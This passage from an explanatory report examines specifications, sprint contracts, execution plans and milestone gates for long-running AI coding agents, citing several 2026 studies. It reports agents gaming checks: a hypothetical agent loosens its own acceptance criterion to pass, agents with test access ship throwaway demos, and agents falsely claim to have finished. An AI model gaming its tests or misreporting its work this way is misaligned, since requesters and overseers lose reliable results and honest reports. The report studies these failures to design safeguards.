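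GitHub has a better answer, which is that going back now takes little effort. When a requirement turns out to be wrong, the developer updates the specification, regenerates the plan and lets the agent redo the work. One pass through all the stages can take hours instead of months, so a team that keeps its specifications small could complete several passes in a week and learn from each. Waterfall projects were slow and expensive to change, and an agent removes much of that delay and expense.

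The answer is weaker for long runs. If the requester notices a wrong assumption in the twentieth hour of a 25-hour job, regenerating the plan may mean discarding most of a day's work. The new code may also differ in places nobody wanted to change, as Böckeler's repeated runs with Tessl suggest.

Approval also requires people to know what they want. Several of the practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that reading an agent's draft helped them work out what they wanted, but their ideas kept developing as they built. Some made a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. For them, a specification approved before any code existed would mostly have recorded their own guesses.

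### Where the method pays

Practitioners mostly save spec-driven development for large or complex features and skip it for bugs, one-off scripts, prototypes and urgent repairs. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories describe new features. Of the 21 interviewees, 18 said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team reported on Reddit that the method used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was any better.

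*When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (InfoQ, 2026) reports two small sets of experiments on the benefit of specifications. In the first, five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services without running the code. They had an approved specification with 20 numbered rules for one service and only a description of the public interface for the other. They found about half of the known defects either way (52.5% with the specification and 51.8% without). With the specification, they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular rule, but they took 48 minutes instead of 27.

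Without the specification, reviewers tied no defects to a rule because they had no rules to cite, and they repeatedly said they could not tell whether the behaviour they saw was intended. In this test, an approved specification did not increase detection, but it did settle arguments about what counts as a defect. Those arguments must be settled before work can be sent back for repair at a gate.

The other experiments tested code writing. On the complex banking service, a weaker model gained about 21 percentage points when it wrote a specification and then implemented it in a fresh step, while a strong model gained about two. The sample was tiny, and some of the gain might have come from the second pass at the problem that the fresh step gave the model. On simple functions, writing a specification first raised the success rate from 59% to 92%, but just asking the model to think about edge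 cases first raised it to 95%.

So the specification itself may contribute little on easy tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that developers may benefit mainly from having to work out their goals before they delegate. To test this, they propose comparing three groups of agents. The first would receive a specification, the second would not see the one its developer had written, and the third would work without one being written. If the first two groups did equally well, writing the specification would matter more than giving it to the agents.

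InfoQ recommends the method for regulated, long-lived systems with many constraints that must stay consistent, and advises against it for throwaway work and tasks a model reliably completes in one attempt. Advice on existing code is less consistent. GitHub thinks the method is most useful for adding features to an established system. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* instead recommends starting with requirements for new projects, and Scott Logic recalls an earlier plan-first routine whose author also thought it worked best on new projects. Böckeler's duplicated classes came from an existing codebase, where an agent has far more to misunderstand.

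Choosing by size also has a weakness, because a small change can affect many features. One interviewee said that such a change "might be related to 10 other features", yet people usually make small changes without a specification. Some practitioners decide instead by how much harm a failure could do. Judged by size, the password reset hardly needs a specification, but a mistake in it could leave a thief logged in to someone's account.

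## The case for writing criteria late and revising them

If people approve a detailed specification before any code exists, they settle the details when they know least about the job. For example, someone requesting a password reset feature can say on the first day that a reset must end all existing sessions. But how to test that depends on how the application tracks logins, which the agent may learn only when it reads the login code. Some developers therefore settle the general requirements early but have agents write the detailed criteria for each milestone just before starting it. If the agents find during the work that a criterion is wrong, they change it.

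Details written too early can also do harm. HireNimbus, a company that maintains software for small service firms, has an agent turn each request into a "contract", which one agent builds from and another tests against. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, report that first drafts sometimes included requirements with no basis in the request, which later agents treated as mandatory. The company added a second pass to remove these requirements.

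### Anthropic's sprint contracts

In the harness Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The developer told the planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to keep the technical design high-level. If the planner specified technical details and got one wrong, the error could spread to everything built on it.

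A specification this general gives an evaluator little to test. "Users can edit levels", for example, doesn't explain what should happen when someone deletes a tile. The harness fills in such details one sprint at a time. In each sprint, a second agent, the generator, builds one feature under a contract that it has negotiated with the evaluator:

1. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works.
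2. The evaluator reviews the proposal to make sure the generator is about to build the right thing.
3. The two reply to each other in files until they agree.
4. The generator writes the code, assesses its own work and hands it over.
5. The evaluator uses the running application in a browser, tests it against the contract and grades the sprint.

The evaluator grades each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the sprint fails if any grade falls below its hard threshold. A good-looking level editor therefore can't make up for a save button that does nothing, as it might if the evaluator averaged the grades. When a sprint fails, the generator gets detailed feedback on what went wrong.

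In the password-reset job, an evaluator that has read the requester's rules should reject a proposal to test the reset on a single laptop. The generator has no finished reset page to fit the criterion to, just as it would have none if the list were fixed at the start. But token storage and the email request already exist by then, and the two agents could agree on criteria that let faults in them pass.

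The developer tried the harness on a request for a retro video game maker. The planner wrote a specification with 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. If the other contracts were about as long, the agents wrote more than 200 criteria, roughly as many as the features that Anthropic's earlier harness listed at the start. So writing criteria late probably doesn't save much work, but it lets the agents see what earlier sprints produced before they write the next criteria.

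The developer could play a game in the finished program. The same model working alone, at less than a twentieth of the cost, produced a game whose characters did not respond to input. This comparison can't show that late criteria made the difference, because the single agent also had no planner or evaluator. Anthropic later removed the sprints when a newer model could manage without them.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, built a version of the sprint contract that covers a whole task instead of one sprint. One agent drafts the deliverables and success criteria, and another scores the draft from 0 to 1 and approves it if the score is at least 0.8. They tried this on five tasks, and three drafts passed in the first round according to the paper's table, though its text gives the rate as 80%. On the blog post task, the reviewer noticed that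 the plan had no step for making charts, and the second draft passed.

The fifth task, a dashboard, had reached only 0.78 after three rounds, but the framework still adopted the drafting agent's latest version. Some limit on rounds is necessary to stop two agents from negotiating forever. But this one lets a drafting agent get the criteria it wanted by never compromising, so it would be better for the harness to ask a person when the limit is reached.

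### OpenAI's living plans

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes an execution plan, or ExecPlan, that a coding agent writes, follows and keeps revising. OpenAI reports that very similar instructions enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The agent must write the ExecPlan for a complete beginner who has only that document and the current files, so that a new session can restart from it alone.

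For each milestone, the plan describes what will exist at the end that did not exist before, which commands to run, and what to expect from them. Each milestone must be independently verifiable. Acceptance has to be "behavior a human can verify", such as a web address that returns "OK" once the server is running. "Added a HealthCheck struct" does not qualify, because it describes the code's internals. Such criteria suit a plan that may change, because they still apply after the agent redesigns the code.

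Four sections record how the work develops, and the agent has to keep all of them current:

- Progress lists finished and unfinished steps, with times.
- Surprises & Discoveries holds unexpected findings, with evidence such as test output.
- The Decision Log gives each decision with its reason, date and author.
- Outcomes & Retrospective compares the result with the original purpose.

When the agent revises the plan, it must carry the change through every section and add a note explaining what changed and why.

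OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) uses an ExecPlan to replace part of an investment system written in COBOL. Codex first documents what the old programs do, including how they round numbers and handle special error codes, and engineers check its description. Codex then writes a validation plan, which specifies the test scenarios and how to compare the old and new programs' outputs on the same data, and updates the acceptance section of the ExecPlan to match. This order makes sense because engineers can't decide whether a one-cent difference is a failure until they know how the old program rounds. Codex still drafts the tests before it writes the new program. The guide is a demonstration and gives no figures on how well the method works.

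### How a discovery changes a later milestone

Suppose an ExecPlan for the password reset gives the reset page this criterion: "after a reset, the sessions table has no rows for this account". While building token storage, the agent reads the login code and finds that the application has no sessions table. It stores a signed cookie in each browser and accepts that cookie for a day. The server keeps no list of sessions, so it has nothing to delete. The agent could revise the plan as follows:

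| Section of the plan | New entry |
|---|---|
| Surprises & Discoveries | There is no sessions table. A login cookie still works after the account's password changes (test output attached). |
| Decision Log | Keep a version number in each account and each cookie. A reset raises the account's number, and the server refuses cookies with an older one. Reason: the server cannot delete cookies from other devices. |
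| Progress | Token storage is finished. New milestone before the reset page: version numbers in login cookies. |
| Validation and acceptance | Old: no rows in the sessions table. New: log in on a laptop and a phone, reset on the laptop, reload both; both show the login page. |
| Revision note | Added a milestone and replaced a criterion of the reset page, because the application keeps sessions in cookies. |

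The requester's rule hasn't changed, but the new criterion tests it better, because an agent could have met the old one by creating a sessions table and leaving it empty.

The agent may not know whether version numbers will work, for instance because checking them could slow down every page. For such cases, OpenAI encourages a prototyping milestone, which tests an idea on a small scale and has its own criteria for keeping or discarding the prototype. The agent might keep the version check if it adds less than five milliseconds per page and otherwise look for another method. Detailed criteria for the next milestone would be guesses until the agent has the prototype's result.

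### Evidence on revising plans

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested revision directly with a system that writes GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out heavy calculations on graphics chips. An architecture agent designs the kernel and writes milestones with conditions for correctness, speed and hardware use. A coding agent writes the code and may not change the design. When the coding agent gets stuck, the harness sends the measurements back to the architecture agent, which revises the plan.

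Across three tasks, the full system's kernels were on average 0.4% faster than expert-written ones. When the system couldn't revise its initial plan, its kernels were 2.3% slower on average, and did worse than the full system's on every task. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once per task, and the differences were between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. When they removed a tool for inspecting machine code, one task improved by almost 18 points. This suggests that single runs vary a lot, so the result is only weak evidence for revision.

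One of their cases also shows how a fixed threshold could block a good design. The architecture agent reorganized a kernel in two steps. The first gained only 0.8%, but it enabled the second, which gained 6.1%. If every milestone had required a 2% gain, the harness would have rejected the first step.

Agents also leave their first plans for legitimate reasons. *3D GameDev Arena* had agents build browser games over several hours. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but it kept working toward the requested game throughout. Most of the work outside the plan served that goal and had typically been approved after the agent wrote the plan. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) therefore recommends judging a long run against its current goal instead of its first plan.

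Revising a criterion is sometimes the only repair that works. Sengupta and colleagues describe a payment feature that passed its tests after two rounds of coding, but the final invoice ignored deposits paid outside the payment service Stripe and did not apply discounts correctly to the final charge. The contract covered neither case, so further coding rounds would have produced the same faults. They emerged only after the feature had passed the gate, so an agent that is free to revise its criteria still has to find out that something is missing.

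### When the builder weakens its own test

Suppose the agent learns about the cookies only at the last gate, when it finds the phone still logged in after a reset. It could add version numbers, or it could amend the criterion to "other devices lose access within 24 hours" because the server cannot delete cookies and they expire after a day anyway. That reason is true, and the new criterion describes observable behaviour, but someone who has stolen the phone could still use the account for up to another day, which the requester's rule was supposed to prevent.

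The ExecPlan instructions might not stop this, because they tell the agent to resolve ambiguities itself and continue to the next milestone without asking the user for next steps. The agent could also do this without trying to cheat. After several failed attempts, its context window is full of reasons why the criterion is hard to meet, and these could make a lenient reading seem sensible.

Control over the criteria matters because agents tend to build whatever the tests check. *Building to the Test* (2026) studied coding agents that were asked to build a software library. Agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Agents without access built too little of the library. An agent that can both see and rewrite the tests has even more room to deliver something the requester didn't want.

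The builder's own tests are also weak evidence, even when nobody has loosened a criterion. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed a hidden set of tests only 52.7% of the time. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when the agent's tests exercised every acceptance criterion, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. This is a good reason for Anthropic's evaluator to review how the generator proposes to verify its work, as well as what it proposes to build.

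When a test fails, OpenAI's COBOL guide suggests prompting Codex for the smallest change to the new program and for "any test adjustments". Allowing those adjustments is risky, but the old program limits the damage because its output is a standard that Codex did not write. Codex could still loosen the definition of matching outputs until a real difference counted as a match.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift as an open challenge. This is easier when the requester has written specific rules. For example, a reviewer can see that "within 24 hours" conflicts with "a reset ends all existing sessions".

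### Rules for amending criteria

One safeguard is to freeze the specification and let only the plan change. OpenAI's 25-hour run did this with separate files. An ExecPlan instead puts the purpose, acceptance criteria and progress notes in one document, all of which the agent may revise. A developer could easily move the requester's rules to a file that the agent can read but not edit. If the agent then discovers that a rule is impossible or mistaken, it should ask the requester to change it.

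ExecPlans rely on a second safeguard, a written reason for each change. This helps readers later understand why a criterion changed, but the 24-hour amendment came with a reason too. Someone other than the builder has to review the reasons and reject bad ones.

A variant of the method, Agent Skills' *Codex execution plans (ExecPlans)*, adds a requirement that the user explicitly accept the plan before the agent starts. The plan also lists constraints and tolerances, such as a maximum number of changed files, failed attempts or hours per milestone. If the agent reaches one of these limits, it has to stop, describe the options and wait for a decision. This keeps an impossible criterion from trapping the agent, as it could under OpenAI's stop-and-fix rule. But changing an acceptance criterion does not itself trigger a stop, so the agent would have to stop before making the 24-hour amendment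 only if it recognized the rule as ambiguous.

Sengupta and colleagues have their harness classify each failed test before anyone changes anything. If the code violates a clear contract, the agent repairs the code. If the contract omitted something or allows several readings, the contract changes, with human approval when the stakes are high. If the test environment caused the failure, the harness adjusts the tests. Whoever classifies the failure could get the contract weakened by calling a bug an ambiguity. HireNimbus gives this job to a separate arbiter, and people take over cases it can't resolve reliably.

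The published systems combine these safeguards in different ways:

| System | Fixed for the builder | Record of reasons | Approval of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sprint contracts | No stated rule | No stated rule | The evaluator agrees to each contract before the sprint; no stated rule for later changes |
| OpenAI's 25-hour run | The specification | Decision notes in the plan | No stated rule |
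| OpenAI's ExecPlans | Nothing | Required for every revision | None required |
| Agent Skills' variant | Listed constraints | Required for every revision | The user approves the first plan and decides when the agent reaches a limit |
| Chen and colleagues' kernel system | The design and milestones | Measurements; causes of failed revisions | The architecture agent makes the changes |
| Sengupta and colleagues' harness | No stated rule | Class of each failure | People approve high-stakes changes |

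There is little evidence on how well any of this prevents weakened criteria. The closest comparison concerns agents that revise a harness. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a loop that accepted every revision. Success on training tasks rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 34% by the eighth round. When the loop accepted only revisions that beat the previous version on the same cases, success on separate test tasks rose from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. The two results measure different things, so they don't show how much the stricter rule contributed. The paper also mentions RegenHarness, a system that forbids the agent that updates it from weakening its acceptance test, but its developers have reported no evaluation of that test.

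ExecPlans call for tests that fail before a code change and pass after it, and developers could extend this rule to amended criteria. At the last gate of the password reset, the two-device criterion fails until the agent adds version numbers, while the 24-hour criterion passes with no new code. A harness could run every amended criterion on the existing code and ask a person to approve any amendment that turns a failure into a pass. Some of these amendments would be legitimate, such as dropping a requirement for a table that does not exist. The check would miss a weaker criterion that still requires some new code, so an evaluator would also have to compare each amendment with the specification.

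## The case for fewer gates as models improve

A developer who adds a gate expects the agent to make mistakes at that point and not notice them. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so a gate that once saved hours of repairs can later just slow the agent down. Anthropic argues that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions can quickly go out of date.

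Anthropic had already seen this happen with a workaround for Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop early. The company's harness periodically cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Anthropic later wrote that with Opus 4.5 the restarts had become "dead weight".

A rough calculation shows when a gate stops being worthwhile. Suppose a gate takes ten minutes, and any fault it finds would take an extra hour to repair at the end of the run. If the gate finds a fault 30% of the time, it saves 18 minutes on average. If a better model brings that down to 10%, the gate saves only six minutes, which is less than it takes to run. In general, a gate saves time when

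*q* × *s* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the gate finds a fault, *s* is the time saved by finding it now instead of at the end, and *c* is the time the gate takes.

Better models make a gate less likely to find a fault, but they may also increase the time saved by finding one, because people give them longer jobs. If a fault would take three extra hours to repair at the end of a longer run, a gate that finds one only 10% of the time saves 18 minutes on average. Before an irreversible step, such as deleting a customer's only copy of their data, a gate can be worth running even if the agent almost never gets that step wrong.

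The argument also applies only to gates that make up for a weakness in the model. When a person approves a specification, they supply information the model lacks about what they want. A stronger model may guess better, but the person who requested the password reset would still have to tell it whether a reset should log out other devices.

### Anthropic's two application runs

Anthropic's evidence comes from the harness with sprint contracts. Using Opus 4.5, the harness produced the playable game maker described in the previous section in ten sprints. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the solo run, which failed.

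The program from the solo run looked fine until the developer tried to play a game. The characters appeared but did not respond, because the connection between the code that defined them and the code that ran the game was broken. Nothing on the screen showed where the problem was. The game from the sprint harness worked, although the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it and a large wall blocked the way through a generated level.

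The developer then tried to simplify the harness, which was slow and expensive. At first, apparently still using Opus 4.5, the developer removed many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that, the developer removed one part at a time.

During this work Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which it described as better at planning, at long tasks and at catching its own mistakes. The developer removed the sprints first, expecting the new model to stay coherent without them. He kept the planner because without it the generator built straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, but had it examine the application at the end of the build instead of after every sprint.

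To test the new harness, the developer asked for a music production program that runs in a web browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator spent more than two of those hours building the program without sprints, and it tested its work before handing it over.

The evaluator still found that core features were missing. Users could see music clips on the timeline but couldn't drag them, and the instruments had no controls. After the generator worked on these problems, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging their edges.

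The specification explicitly included the features found missing in the first round, so a final comparison with it was clearly useful. It is less clear whether earlier gates would have helped. A generator can add dragging to a finished timeline fairly easily. If it had stored the music in a way that made dragging impossible, fixing that after two hours would have taken much more work.

These two runs don't show what the sprints contributed, because they differ in the model, the task and the harness, and the developer had also added instructions on how to build AI features into the programs. A fairer test would give both models the same request, with and without sprints, and repeat each combination several times. The developer compared versions of the harness while simplifying it, but describes the results without giving scores.

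Anthropic considers an evaluator worthwhile when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone, and unnecessary overhead otherwise, so its conclusion is not a general case against gates. Building a game maker was close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do reliably alone, and Opus 4.6 extended that limit. A developer applying this rule needs to know in advance whether the model can do the task reliably alone, and can't rely on the agent's own reports for this, since Zeng and colleagues found false claims of success even from Opus 5.5.

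### One lasting goal in Codex

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a feature that lets a user set a single end goal. Codex then chooses its own steps and keeps working until the evidence shows that it has met the goal. OpenAI recommends this for jobs with a clear goal but an uncertain route, such as speeding up a slow program. Milestones for such a job are hard to plan because each step depends on the last measurement.

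According to OpenAI, the strongest goals define six things. Its main example concerns the checkout of an online shop:

| Part | What the user specifies | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | 95% of requests take less than 120 milliseconds |
| Verification surface | The test, report or other evidence that proves it | The checkout benchmark |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | All correctness tests still pass |
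| Boundaries | Which files, tools and data Codex may use | The checkout service, the benchmark's data and related tests |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt | Record the change, the benchmark result and the best next experiment |
| Blocked stop condition | When to give up, and what to report | If the benchmark can't run or no valid options remain, report the attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and the input needed |

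Codex normally works through one request, reports the result and waits. When a goal is active, it checks the evidence after each turn. If it hasn't reached the goal, it starts another turn, provided that some of the budget remains, no other work is pending and no user message is waiting. If Codex makes no tool call during an automatic turn, the harness doesn't start another, which prevents an endless series of idle turns.

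Codex may mark a goal complete only after checking it against evidence such as files, test results or benchmark output. In the checkout example, an improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds isn't enough, and neither is a time below 120 if a correctness test fails. When the budget runs out, Codex has to stop, summarize its progress and name the next useful step, but the goal still counts as unfinished. Only the user or the system can pause or clear a goal, so Codex can't delete one that proves difficult.

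OpenAI's stop-and-fix rule could trap an agent on an impossible criterion, and the blocked stop condition addresses this weakness. In OpenAI's example, Codex was given the goal of reproducing a paper on using neural networks to hedge financial risks. It had to attempt every headline result and report separately what it had reproduced, what it had only approximated and what it could not repeat. The paper did not include the random seeds or the trained networks, so an exact repetition was impossible. Codex rebuilt much of the work and reported a partial reproduction. With a criterion such as "reproduce the paper", it would have had to fail or exaggerate its results.

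Giving the agent a single goal removes the fixed order of milestones and the rule that each must pass before the next begins, but it doesn't necessarily mean fewer checks. In the checkout example, Codex runs the benchmark after every change to see whether it helped. A single goal works well when one measurement can track progress throughout the job. The password reset has no such measurement, and the test that logs in on two devices can't pass until most of the feature exists. With only a goal, the agent would have to decide what to check before then.

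As of June 2026, OpenAI still recommended milestones. Its *Follow a goal* told users to have Codex work in checkpoints and keep a short progress log, and suggested running tests after each checkpoint in large refactors (reorganizations of existing code). One sample goal is for Codex to carry out a written plan, "creating tests for each milestone". If progress reports became vague, OpenAI advised telling Codex exactly which checkpoint matters next and which command proves it has been reached.

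This advice predates Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't settle whether developers should still use milestones with the models of late 2026. OpenAI evidently saw no conflict between a lasting goal and intermediate checks, but it gives no measurements of how well goals work with or without milestones.

### Comparisons with and without intermediate checks

Five papers from 2026 tested agents with and without some form of intermediate check. Two of them concern agents that operate a computer. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's claim to have finished a subtask doesn't count until a verifier has looked for evidence, for example in files or on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that works in rounds. In each round, a manager writes acceptance criteria for one subtask, an executor carries it out,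 and an auditor inspects the result but can't change it.

The other three cover different kinds of work. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) gave a web-browsing agent a checklist of subgoals and had it review its progress at every step. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) added checks to a small model that answers questions by searching documents. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added checks after each stage of Spec Kit.

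| Paper | Tasks | Model | Without checks | With checks | Cost of the version with checks | Did the test isolate the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | OSWorld-Verified: tasks in desktop applications | Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 46.9% | Same limit of 100 steps | No |
| | | Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 62.2% | | |
| | | MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | 78.9% | | |
| Ma and colleagues | WeaveBench: 114 tasks that combine windows and command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times the tokens | No |
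| | Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer tokens | No |
| | OSWorld 2.0: 108 long desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times the output tokens | No |
| Wang and colleagues | WebArena-Lite: 165 tasks on websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 32.1% | A progress review at every step | No; planning came with them |
| Afoud and Wu | Five questions, each asked twice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | About 3% more input tokens | No; protection against loops came with them |
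| Taghavi and Bhavani | 32 features in five code repositories | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.51 out of 5 | 3.57 out of 5 | 31 minutes instead of 24 | Yes |

The agents with checks did better in every row, but in most cases the researchers changed several things at once. A direct test of whether milestone gates become unnecessary as models improve would run several generations of a model on the same tasks, with and without the gates, and keep the rest of the harness the same. None of the five studies does this, although two compare stronger and weaker models.

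### Do stronger models benefit less?

If gates make up for a model's weaknesses, stronger models should gain less from them. The results of Wu and colleagues partly fit this. Their system cut failures by 45% for Qwen3.5-27B but by only 15% for MiniMax-M3, the strongest of the three models. It cut them by 27% for Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest, perhaps because a weak model can't complete some subtasks however often a verifier rejects its work. Three models from two developers are too few to establish a trend.

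The verifier was also only one part of StructAgent, which included a planner, advice drawn from earlier runs and special tools for office programs. Agent S3, an older framework, lacks the rule that only a verifier may record progress, but it still raised Qwen3.5-27B to 60.2%, two points less than StructAgent. Most of the gain on that model therefore doesn't seem to require the rule.

In individual runs, the verifier did prevent false finishes. One task required the agent to enter the host city of three conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. The agent declared the spreadsheet finished with 8 of the 21 cities filled in, and the final check kept rejecting it until all 21 were there. In the comparison run without this check, many cells stayed empty. But verifiers also cause failures. Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs and blamed the verifier in 30% of them. Sometimes it had accepted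 weak evidence, and sometimes it had missed that a condition was already met.

Ma and colleagues' results fit the idea less well. On 17 game tasks, their harness raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.68 to 0.81 while using a third fewer tokens. Qwen 3.7-Plus, a weaker model on these tasks, rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but its token use more than tripled. They suggest that a stronger model satisfies the auditor in fewer rounds. In the calculation above, a better model can lower *c* as well as *q*, so the gate may remain worthwhile.

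The scores for individual games support Anthropic's view that checks help most near the limit of what a model can do. Opus gained most from the harness where it had done badly alone, rising from 0.36 to 0.94 at the card game FreeCell, for instance. On the three tasks where it had scored above 0.95 alone, it did slightly worse with the harness. Chance probably explains some of this, since an unusually good or bad run tends to be followed by a more typical one.

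On 34 desktop tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Opus completed 12 with the harness and 7 without it. Part of this gain may have come from the harness's ability to switch between the screen and the command line, whereas the comparison run took one action at a time. The same caveat applies to Qwen's result on the full set.

Ma and colleagues also introduced the auditor together with the manager and a fresh context window for every subtask, and they never removed the auditor alone in their main experiments. In one task they describe, the agent had to format a document's headings through the menus of LibreOffice, a free office program. Without the harness, the agent edited the file directly and scored zero, although the headings looked right. With the harness, the executor used the menus, and the auditor then confirmed that all 15 headings were correct. The auditor found no errors, so the better result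 probably came from the clearer instructions or the fresh context. Auditing used between 19% and 38% of the harness's tokens, depending on the benchmark, so it would be useful to know how much of the gain it produced.

### When subgoals get in the way

To measure how well subgoals would work as strict gates, Wang and colleagues had a model write subgoals for each task, then compared which ones an agent completed with whether it succeeded at the whole task. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But only 60% of successful runs completed every subgoal, because the agent sometimes found another valid route. A harness that required every subgoal would have stopped or delayed the other 40% of successful runs.

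Partial completion was more informative, since the chance of success rose steadily with the number of completed subgoals. Wang and colleagues therefore used the list of subgoals to help the agent decide what to do next. Gemini 2.5 Pro then completed half of the tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, up from 30%, but did slightly worse on Reddit.

A gate whose criteria describe a route instead of a result can fail an agent that gets the right result another way. For example, "Open the account settings, then click Security" fails an agent that reaches the same page through a search. A stronger model may well find more routes than the planner thought of, and if so, such gates would become more harmful as models improve. A criterion such as "both devices show the login page" avoids this problem because it describes only the result.

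Wang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, with rewards for progress toward subgoals. It completed 43.0% of the tasks, compared with 35.1% after an earlier training method without such rewards. This suggests that training could make some gates unnecessary, since a model that has learned to work through milestones may need fewer reminders from its harness.

Dividing a task can also do harm. In an experiment by Afoud and Wu, a version with checks but no planner answered eight of ten questions. When they added a planner that split each question into subtasks, it answered one. Four subtasks shared a budget of twelve steps, so each had just enough steps to search, read a passage and answer, but not to search again if the first search failed.

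Errors also got past the checks between subtasks. One question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England. The agent picked the wrong person in the second subtask and built on that mistake in the third. Every intermediate answer passed because each was a name of the right kind that appeared in the documents, and no check tested whether the answers were consistent with each other.

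The experiment is too small to support broad conclusions about verification. Repeating the runs with checks gave identical results, so the eight correct answers cover only four different questions. The versions with checks also blocked repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone may explain why those versions did better, since the agents without checks kept calling the same tool until they ran out of steps or tokens. Afoud and Wu deliberately used a very small model, so the result is weak evidence about the models that people trust with long jobs.

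### Testing the checks alone

Taghavi and Bhavani came closest to isolating the effect of intermediate checks. They added a validator to Spec Kit that checks each of its three documents after the agent writes it, looking for problems such as a plan that refers to files that don't exist. The validator also runs the project's tests after the coding stage. Separately, they added a step in which the agent searches the existing code before each stage. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the resulting code from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

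The checks alone raised the average grade from 3.51 to 3.57 and added about seven minutes per feature. The search alone raised it to 3.53, and both together raised it to 3.66, with an average time of 37 minutes. The combined gain was statistically significant but small. Agents that skipped the three documents and went straight to coding scored 3.46, so writing the documents also made little difference.

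Human reviewers did not share the grader's preference. For six of the features, Taghavi and Bhavani showed reviewers two anonymous versions of the code, one by the system with both additions and one by the system with neither. The reviewers preferred the version made without the additions 19 times and the version made with them 8 times, and called the other 33 comparisons a tie.

The projects' existing tests can't settle the disagreement, because nearly all of them passed no matter which version of the system wrote the code. On SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 real software problems with tests for each solution, the two additions raised the success rate from 56.5% to 58.2%, about five more problems. The agent wrote no specification or plan in that comparison, so the additions applied only to the coding stage.

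The features also took the agents well under an hour each. A wrong file name in a plan does little harm when the agent discovers it ten minutes later, so gates help least on short jobs like these. Taghavi and Bhavani recommend their system mainly for riskier or more complex work, but they did not test it on runs lasting many hours.

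## Do criteria written in advance anticipate the failures that occur?

A gate can catch only failures that violate one of its criteria. To catch more, a developer can write better criteria or check the existing ones more thoroughly.

Suppose a run has ten milestones, and the agent has a 5% chance of introducing a serious defect in each. Without gates, the chance that all ten are free of serious defects is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%. Now add a gate after each milestone. With coverage *c* and detection *d*, the gate catches a share *c* × *d* of the defects, and the agent repairs those. If *p* is the chance of a defect and *n* the number of milestones, the share of runs that end without a serious defect is

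(1 − *p* × (1 − *c* × *d*))ⁿ.

| Coverage | Detection | Defects caught | Runs without a serious defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | No gates | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 90% | 54% | 79% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 91% |

With 60% coverage, even a check that never misses a violation leaves almost one run in five defective. Ten more points of coverage would raise the share of runs without defects from 79% to 83%, and ten more points of detection would raise it to 82%, so a point of coverage helps only slightly more than a point of detection. Coverage is still the priority because it can rise by forty points and detection by only ten. If coverage were 90% and detection 60%, better tests would be the priority.

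The calculation assumes that every milestone carries the same risk regardless of what happened before, that the agent repairs each caught defect without causing another, that gates never reject good work, and that a defect missed at one gate stays missed. Repairs can fail, and then fewer runs end clean. The first assumption is wrong when a missed defect leads to others, as the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest it often does, but the percentages don't change because the run already counts as defective. If most defects occur in a few hard jobs, more runs end clean than the table shows.

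The 60% and 90% figures are invented. As with Fagan's ratio, nobody can calculate a real gate's coverage exactly, because some failures go unnoticed.

### A failure nobody listed

Suppose the agent has repaired the two faults found at the last gate of the password reset, so all five rows of the table now pass. Someone who enters an address with an account sees "We have sent you a link." Anyone else sees "No account uses this address", which helps a user who has mistyped. But a stranger can submit a long list of addresses and learn which of their owners have accounts. On a clinic's website, that alone may reveal something private, and on any website a thief can use it to choose which accounts to attack.

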